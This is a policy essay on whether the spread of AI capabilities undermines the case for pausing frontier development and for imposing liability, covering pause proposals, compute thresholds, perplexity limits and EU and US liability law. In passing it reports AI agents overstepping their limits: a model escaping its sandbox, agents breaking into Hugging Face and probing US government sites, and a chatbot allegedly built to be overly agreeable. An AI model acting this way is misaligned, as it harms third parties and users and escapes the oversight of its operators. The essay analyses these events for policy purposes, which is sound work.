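President Trump relied on this claim in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry figures had called for limits on the speed of AI development. Trump called the opposition to AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that whoever wins AI wins (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

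*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) summarises a more careful version of the objection, set out by the blogger Scott Alexander. On this view, campaigns for a slowdown would mainly affect the United States, and within it the companies that care most about safety. Developers elsewhere, or more reckless ones at home, would then build the dangerous systems first. The argument's two main premises are that building such a system is attractive enough that somebody will always do it, and that those who abstain cannot stop or persuade the rest.

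The second premise fails if the parties can reach a verifiable agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes the chief executive of every major AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". If he is right, the difficulty of disarming alone is as much a reason for a common rule as for a race. But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

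Katja Grace, an AI researcher, disputes the first premise. Grace lists technologies that seem valuable but whose development or adoption has been greatly slowed by worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argues that economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

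The list shows that restraint is common, including restraint that leads to deaths, but not every example helps Grace's case. The list also includes nuclear power and fracking, which some countries rejected while others pursued them. Germany has closed its last reactors while China builds new ones, and France banned fracking while the United States expanded it. Grace also concedes that states may have neglected some weapons because they are not useful.

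### Three cases of restraint

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous microbes by accident. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. As far as anyone knows, laboratories respected the moratorium. But it lasted only about seven months and applied to a small field that depended on public grants and had little commercial involvement. These scientists lost little by waiting, and they expected to resume their experiments.

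Human germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. Grace considers it a notable example of restraint because countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other countries did not rush to follow. They had little to fear from falling behind, because any national advantage would take decades to appear, and parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos. Some American start-ups have since raised money for embryo editing, so the restraint may weaken as people see a way to profit from editing.

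Biological weapons are the least favourable example for supporters of restraint. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, joined it, and secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the cause only in 1992.

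The Soviet programme shows that a rival may build weapons that others have given up, but this does not mean the United States was wrong to abstain. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and gained little from biological ones. The treaty's main weakness was that cheating was easy to hide, because a small laboratory can grow anthrax with much the same equipment that others use for vaccines.

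| Case | Profit from going ahead | Ease of detection | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little at the time | Good, since few laboratories could do the work and scientists wanted to publish | Little at the time | Voluntary halt held for about seven months |
| Human germline editing | Small so far | Fairly good, since it involves patients and births | None in the near term | One known breach, in 2018 |
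| Biological weapons | None | Poor | High in Soviet eyes, low in American ones | Most states comply, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not | High | Brief pauses by single companies |

Frontier AI combines high profit with high military value, which none of the other three did, so voluntary restraint is harder to achieve. But its development is easier to detect than a biological weapons programme, at least while training requires a large data centre.

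AI companies sometimes pause development even while racing each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so the pause is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long one.

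### Which demands the objection defeats

The objection defeats any demand to withdraw published weights from everyone or to keep a fixed capability from criminals forever. It is also a strong argument against asking one company or country to permanently give up a profitable and militarily useful system while its rivals continue.

Demands that apply before release, such as securing weights, testing models and limiting the largest training runs, withstand this objection. So do joint limits that the parties can check. Rules on liability and harmful uses, and demands to prepare defences, do not depend on preventing AI from spreading.

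Some of the surviving demands can only delay the spread of capabilities. Supporters of the objection tend to treat such a delay as worthless. Grace criticises this habit of reasoning as if a halt that cannot last forever would last no time at all. A six-month delay helps a hospital that needs five months to replace its vulnerable software a good deal more than one that needs three years.

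## Whether diffusion defeats the case for a pause on frontier development

A pause halts the development of AI systems beyond a stated level. How diffusion affects it depends on who stops. When one company stops, rivals with equally good models carry on. When one country stops, foreign developers a few months behind can catch up and perhaps pass it. If every state able to train a frontier model stopped, nobody could openly overtake them, but a secret project would need less compute every year.

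### What campaigners ask for

The campaign group PauseAI has changed its demand as models have improved. PauseAI (2024) wanted a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. That covered any model with more than 10¹² weights, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems". The group now wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually backed by a binding treaty, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The newer wording suits a world in which anyone can download a model far better than GPT-4, but it no longer sets a specific threshold at which developers would have to stop.

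In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched a statement against superintelligence signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, among others (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Stuart Russell, another signatory, said this is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The statement contains no compute threshold, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide which training runs to stop.

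*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

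The MIRI threshold is well below today's frontier. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They would let people keep using existing models.

Other advocates would accept less at first. Holly Elmore, in *Pause World*, thinks a treaty between the United States and China alone would be a strong base for a wider pause. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty, under which states would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. States would then not have to guess a compute threshold years ahead. But if the institutes decide late, those behind the frontier may be only months from the same capability, or may already have it.

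### When one company stops

OpenAI has halted some of its own work twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI described that halt as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

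*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September halt followed a review of incidents on US government websites. In one case, OpenAI's agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. In another, they found developer keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as new problems emerged. It later said the halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

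During that halt OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was weighing this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The two halts lasted about 25 days in total. The best open-weight model in December was about three months behind the best closed ones, so OpenAI could have lost all 25 days and still been ahead of that model. American rivals were much closer. In October, OpenAI's best model was only tied for first on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI has since written that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible, though outsiders can't measure it.

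Halts like these can still serve a purpose despite diffusion, because OpenAI was trying to fix its own containment and could do so in days. Diffusion would defeat a year-long pause by one company, at least if the aim was to keep the world from having more capable systems.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, and that agreement could be difficult. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to coordinate a pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. They could hire one auditor to test all their models and stop if any model failed, or a law could require both the tests and the pause. Antitrust law is an obstacle to the private versions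 because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. A government could remove that obstacle by passing an exemption or making the pause compulsory.

### When one country stops

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Measured lags suggest six months is about right for cyberattack skills but too long for general ability. PauseAI wants individual countries to pause now, but does not expect any country to give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue.

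In September, President Trump rejected a pause, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". But a large lead would make a short pause less risky, since the argument that China would overtake the United States is strongest when the lead is small.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking. A follower can train on the answers of the leader's models, read its papers and copy methods that the leader has already shown to work. Once the follower reaches where the leader stopped, it has nothing left to copy and must find the next improvements itself. Chinese developers would have to do this with much less compute than American ones have today.

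Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind and American developers stop for a year. If the Chinese developers kept up their usual pace, they would be nine months ahead by the end. If their pace halved once they caught up and had nobody to follow, they would be four and a half months ahead. So the reply that followers depend on leaders is correct, but that dependence only reduces the loss. Unless the followers nearly stop, a country that pauses alone for longer than its lead will probably fall behind.

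A pause on training would not stop distillation. Followers could keep learning from the American models already on sale, and the United States would have to restrict access to those models to slow its followers further. The pausing country would also have little leverage over a rival that kept training. Hendrycks and his co-authors would deter such a rival by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Carrying out that threat against a nuclear-armed state would be very dangerous.

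The case for one country pausing alone is therefore strongest when the pause lasts a few weeks or months and has a specific task to complete, or when it is meant to open negotiations. Condon reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. That agreement is a small opening for negotiations, but it falls far short of a commitment to pause.

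### How long a joint halt could last

A halt by both the United States and China would stop the two countries most likely to overtake a paused rival. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, the halt would still fail in perhaps a couple of years, when the next country caught up. They expect most states to join if both powers pressed them to. Secret projects would then set the limit on a global halt, because catch-up progress reduces the compute they need.

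To see how long that takes, suppose a dangerous system would need 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and a secret project can use 10²⁴ FLOP without anyone noticing. The compute requirement has to fall 10,000-fold before the project can build the system. The table also shows smaller gaps, in case a dangerous system needs less compute or a secret project can use more unnoticed.

| Catch-up progress (r) | 10,000-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
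|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4 years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 20 | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

The inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, or whether compute alone would produce one. The Colossus 2 data centre could do roughly 10²⁸ FLOP in six months. About 160 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, drawing some 200 kilowatts before cooling, which would be fairly easy to hide. Even a group with only 16 H100s might reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under two years, since the full text of *An International Agreement* (2025) puts a run of 10²² FLOP on that many chips at around a week.

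The real times could be shorter, because hidden projects might obtain better chips every year. If their compute grew by half annually, the 8.4 years at r = 3 would become about six. They could also save time by starting from a published model instead of training one from scratch. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by banning further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP, but the weights are already on private machines around the world, where inspectors can't see what people do with them.

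A secret team with enough compute would still need skilled staff, good data and many experiments to succeed, and someone might report it.

Whether two or eight years is enough depends on what the pause is for. Two years could be enough to secure the leading labs' weights, build better monitoring of AI agents, or replace vulnerable software in essential services. It would probably not be enough for the alignment research that MIRI has in mind. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. They also doubt that AI systems could safely do the research faster, because early systems might be misaligned or unable to solve the problem.

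A demand for a pause is easier to judge if it specifies what work must be done and how to tell when it is finished. The Future of Life Institute's statement gives conditions for ending the ban but no estimate of how long meeting them would take. If it took twenty years, none of the rates in the table would allow a pause that long unless the pause also lowered r.

### Whether training would keep getting cheaper

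The estimates of r come from a period when developers spent more on compute every year and tested new methods at ever larger scale. A pause would change those conditions, so r might fall.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how much compute each innovation's experiments had used and how powerful the hardware was, then counted how many of those experiments would have been possible under various caps. About half could have been run with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

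The experiments behind the transformer took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in three and a half hours. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut training compute about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress if the compute needed falls threefold a year. Another quarter of the 36 innovations used hardly any training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, for example, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

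How far r would fall if half of the innovations survived depends on which ones, since some matter far more than others. Suppose the survivors account for half of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. An r of 3 would then fall to about 1.7 and an r of 20 to about 4.5, and every time in the table would double. That delay would be worthwhile, but still short of the decades that MIRI wants to allow for.

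Barnett's method probably understates the compute that innovation takes, because papers seldom report failed experiments and often leave large-scale testing to others. The study also leaves out closed models and post-training. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, and might look for methods that suit small machines. The compute used for innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might then start to slow research.

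Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give more reason to expect r to fall. In their model, the efficiency of algorithms, A, improves at a rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, A still improves, but more and more slowly.

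The model was built to forecast slowdowns in spending, but it can also describe a pause. If E stayed constant, r started at 3 and β was 0.2, a 10,000-fold gain would take about 24 years instead of 8.4. A higher β would make it take longer. This estimate relies heavily on the assumption that experimental compute is the only constraint on research. The model leaves out any speed-up from AI systems doing the research, and Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

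The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Barnett measured the compute that successful experiments used, while the model by Whitfill and colleagues covers all the compute used to search for them. Chinese labs use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that the search takes a lot of compute. A pause that also capped experiments would probably lower r, but nobody can say by how much, and it would be rash to plan on a fall large enough for the pause to last decades.

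Some advocates want to restrict research itself. Scher and colleagues would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes their proposed treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. PauseAI has suggested limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips.

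A ban on research would be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Inspectors can look for the heat a data centre gives off, but a new training method may fit in a few pages. Research is easier to monitor while it depends on a small number of experts, but it will depend on them less as AI gets better at research. Still, a ban would end most open work on these methods at universities and large companies, which would risk their reputations and funding by breaking it. That could also slow secret projects, since they would have fewer published ideas to use.

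### How intrusive enforcement would become

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so at first the MIRI limit would affect companies, universities and a few rich individuals. To keep blocking the same capability, the coalition would have to lower the limit as training needed fewer chips. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years at r = 3, and in about eleven months at r = 20. After that, inspectors would have to check gaming computers. Scher and colleagues oppose monitoring consumer machines and doubt that it is possible, which is one of their reasons for restricting research early.

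Critics object that whoever controlled chips to enforce a pause would control a resource much of the economy depends on, and could use it to entrench an authoritarian government. Inspectors can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but chips are general-purpose, and no known mechanism can single out dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy. On this view, a pause could cause its own catastrophe, particularly where democratic institutions are already weakening.

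Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They also say that narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency could limit abuse.

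Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and a small group would control it. It is a weaker defence of a system that lasts decades, because safeguards written for a few thousand data centres may not survive being extended to private homes. The objection therefore counts most against a long halt with a falling limit. A pause of two or three years that covered only large clusters would need little more surveillance than the chip controls the US government is already considering.

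### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits, short of a pause, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for it, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for violations.

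They suggested perplexity as a measure. Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p over a sample of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit because it accounts for improvements in pretraining methods. A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity, however little compute was used to train it. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

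Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss record and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns in its post that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

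Ivanov found that open-weight models still improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity. If the same held for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because labs under a limit would put more effort into whatever it did not cover.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that labs could also game the measure. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read a lab's training code and data.

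Larsen and colleagues worry more that labs at the limit would keep discovering better methods without applying them to larger models. Someone could leak or steal those methods, or a lab could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict this research too, but would still favour the proposal if an independent body enforced it. They think gaining time now is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good.

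They are probably right about labs that are roughly level and all sign up. If only American companies adopted a limit, they could still be overtaken, though more slowly. If the leaders' progress fell to half its usual speed while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, a three-month lead would last six months.

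## Demanding liability for harm

Civil liability makes a person or company pay for harm it has wrongfully caused. A claim needs an injured party, a defendant and a court that can make the defendant pay. Liability doesn't depend on a chokepoint, so a victim can sue whether one company holds a model's weights or a million people do. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to take care before release. Diffusion still makes liability harder to enforce, because the more people have a model, the more likely it is that whoever misused it is abroad, penniless or impossible to identify.

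### Fault, danger and defect

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and thereby caused their injury. In one common test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A developer that skipped a $1 million safety test that would have prevented $5 million in expected harm was probably negligent. But outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran, or what the tests it skipped would have found.

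Under strict liability, people must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Both are strictly liable because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for this too, on the ground that developers cannot fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. The doctrine normally covers only uncommon activities. Training a frontier model is still uncommon, but running a downloaded one is not, so the argument is weaker against the many people who do that.

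Under product liability, the claimant has to show that a product was defective, but often doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. It is hard to say when a model is defective. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. Similarly, a model that helps a criminal may not be defective unless its developer promised that it would refuse and a simple trick gets past the refusal.

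### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

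GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the starting date, so the new rules probably do not cover them in their original form. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses themselves. A company whose files are destroyed by a hacker also gets nothing under the directive, which is a serious gap because cyberattacks are the best-documented form of misuse.

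A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree.

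In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want such a law back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development too. Harm can occur at that stage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The product directive leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

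The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so most claims rely on state law. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would be strictly liable if a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

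The bill covers financial harm and has no exemption for open-source models. Its headings mention harm to businesses, but it lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. A hacked company might therefore have to rely on an attorney general or on state law. *AI LEAD Act*, a page on the bill tracker PolicySoup, shows the bill as still in committee. A larger AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a part whose section headings closely match those of this bill.

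### One injury and four possible defendants

Suppose a lab in China publishes a model's weights under a licence that allows any change. A company in another country retrains the model to refuse fewer requests, then hosts it. A software firm there builds an IT-support assistant on the hosted model and sells it under its own brand. A subscriber uses the assistant to break into a local clinic's network, and the attack stops an infusion pump, injuring a patient.

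| Defendant | What the patient must prove under the EU directive | What the patient must prove under the AI LEAD Act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that published the weights | The model was defective and the defect caused the injury | Careless design, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, caused the injury | The lab is abroad and others changed the model |
| Company that modified and hosts the model | The modified model was defective and caused the injury | The same as against the lab, if the company substantially modified the model or nobody can make the lab answer | The company may have few assets |
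| Firm that sells the assistant | The assistant was defective and caused the injury | The same as against the lab, if nobody can make the lab answer | The firm may have few assets |
| Subscriber | Not covered, so the patient would sue under national law for deliberate harm | Intentional misuse caused the injury | Finding the subscriber, who may also have no money |

The lab is the hardest company to sue. A court would have to accept jurisdiction over it, and the patient would then have to collect any damages in China. In Europe the lab could also argue that the defect probably did not exist when it published the model, because the host trained away the refusals. The subscriber's crime would help the lab less, since the directive does not reduce a company's liability because someone else contributed to the harm. The crime might matter more in an ordinary negligence case, because courts often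 refuse to hold a defendant liable for another person's deliberate crime unless it was foreseeable.

The lab could also claim the directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the preamble to the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), putting such software in an open repository does not count as placing it on the market unless the supplier does so in the course of business. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and gives away the weights, so a court could reasonably treat the release as commercial. A hobbyist who posts a modified model for free would normally be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a product, the company is liable instead of the hobbyist.

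In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits. If a developer failed to do so, the Attorney General could ask a court to bar it from deploying its models in the country. Having an agent makes it easier to start a case against a developer, but not to seize the developer's assets.

The host is a better target. Under the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A host that doesn't change the model might still be liable as the importer, which is whoever first puts a foreign product on the EU market.

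The American bill has a loophole for hosts. A change does not count as substantial if the developer authorised it, and a licence that allows any change arguably authorises them all. But another provision closes most of this loophole. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, anyone who deploys the model may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been.

The firm selling the assistant is exposed to liability for a similar reason. European law treats a company that puts its own brand on a product as the manufacturer. Under the American bill, a court would have to dismiss the firm from the case if the developer was present and able to pay and the firm had not substantially modified or misused the model. A firm that built on an OpenAI model would usually have that protection, but one that built on the Chinese lab's model would not. The rule would give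 businesses a financial reason to choose models whose developers can pay for harm, without a ban on hosting foreign models.

The patient's best strategy in Europe is to sue every company within reach. When several companies are liable for the same damage, a court can make any one of them pay all of it, and a company that pays can try to recover a share from the rest. In practice, the host and the software firm would pay the absent lab's share.

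### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of designing it to win users' trust by being overly agreeable. They allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to the product. OpenAI responded that it has parental controls and other protections for young users, and that it will work with states on rules for the whole industry.

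Florida had sued in June, adding product liability and negligence to its consumer-protection claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits.

OpenAI is about the easiest AI defendant to sue. It is a well-funded American company that runs ChatGPT itself and can look up what the chatbot told a user. The eight states also rely on consumer-protection law, which concerns what a company told its customers, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Those advantages mostly disappear when the defendant is a foreign lab that published its model's weights. A victory for the states would show that existing law can reach a company offering a closed model, but it would be little evidence that the law can reach developers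 of open-weight models.

Some of the states' demands go well beyond compensation and would restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, OpenAI would face something close to a pause while its competitors continued.

### Tracing the harm to a model

OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Investigators could trace the break-in to OpenAI because the company was running the agents itself.

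A criminal who runs a downloaded model on a rented server leaves the model's developer with no record of the attack. The victim may never learn which model the criminal used, and ordering the developer to disclose evidence doesn't help if it has none. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts that suing companies can work but points out that it does not cover agents with no owner. Someone could start such an agent and then abandon it.

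Even a victim who identifies the model used in an attack may still struggle to hold the lab liable if similar models were available. If three labs have published models with the same hacking skill, each can argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with another lab's model. Courts do not always accept this argument, since a poisoner usually cannot escape liability by showing that someone else had poison too. But the argument gets stronger as capabilities spread, particularly when the claim is that a lab should have withheld its weights.

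Design claims face a related difficulty. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient would normally have to show that the lab could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. Better refusal training might not qualify, because anyone with the weights can remove it. Withholding the weights may have been the only effective alternative, and it is unclear whether a court would call that a design. The bill drops the requirement when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", but few judges would apply that phrase to a model that thousands of businesses use.

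Lawsuits can also take several years, while open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months. By the time a court decides that a lab should not have published a model, the lab will probably have published several better ones. Liability therefore has to work mainly by deterring developers, which requires them to think that losing a case is likely and would be expensive.

### When the harm is larger than the defendant

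A defendant cannot pay more than it owns. If a company's assets are A and it causes harm H with probability p, its expected payment is

p × min(H, A)

Suppose a host's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $20 million. If the host is worth only $50 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is $500,000, one-fortieth of the expected harm. A precaution that cost $3 million and halved the risk would prevent $10 million in expected harm but save the host only $250,000. A host that cared only about money would not take it, even under strict liability.

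Large companies could pay damages for a $2 billion harm, but not for an engineered pandemic. As dangerous capabilities spread from a few rich developers to many small hosts and users, it becomes more common for the liable party to be unable to pay.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the host had to carry $500 million of cover, victims could recover up to that amount. Assuming that the 1 per cent risk is annual, the insurer would have to charge at least $5 million a year. Full cover of $2 billion would cost at least $20 million a year, two-fifths of the host's assets, so the host would probably have to reduce the risk or stop offering the model. Insurers could also demand safeguards and inspect them. But they have few past claims to use in pricing the risk from a new hacking skill, and if premiums do not fall when a company takes more care, insurance weakens its reason to do so.

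Nuclear power offers a precedent. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable up to a fixed sum and require it to carry insurance. The EU's product liability directive excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover. These schemes cover a small number of licensed plants. A government could require the same of large model hosts, but not of everyone who has a copy of the weights.

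### Weil's punitive damages

Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Weil would therefore make companies pay for this risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the company for the catastrophe it had risked.

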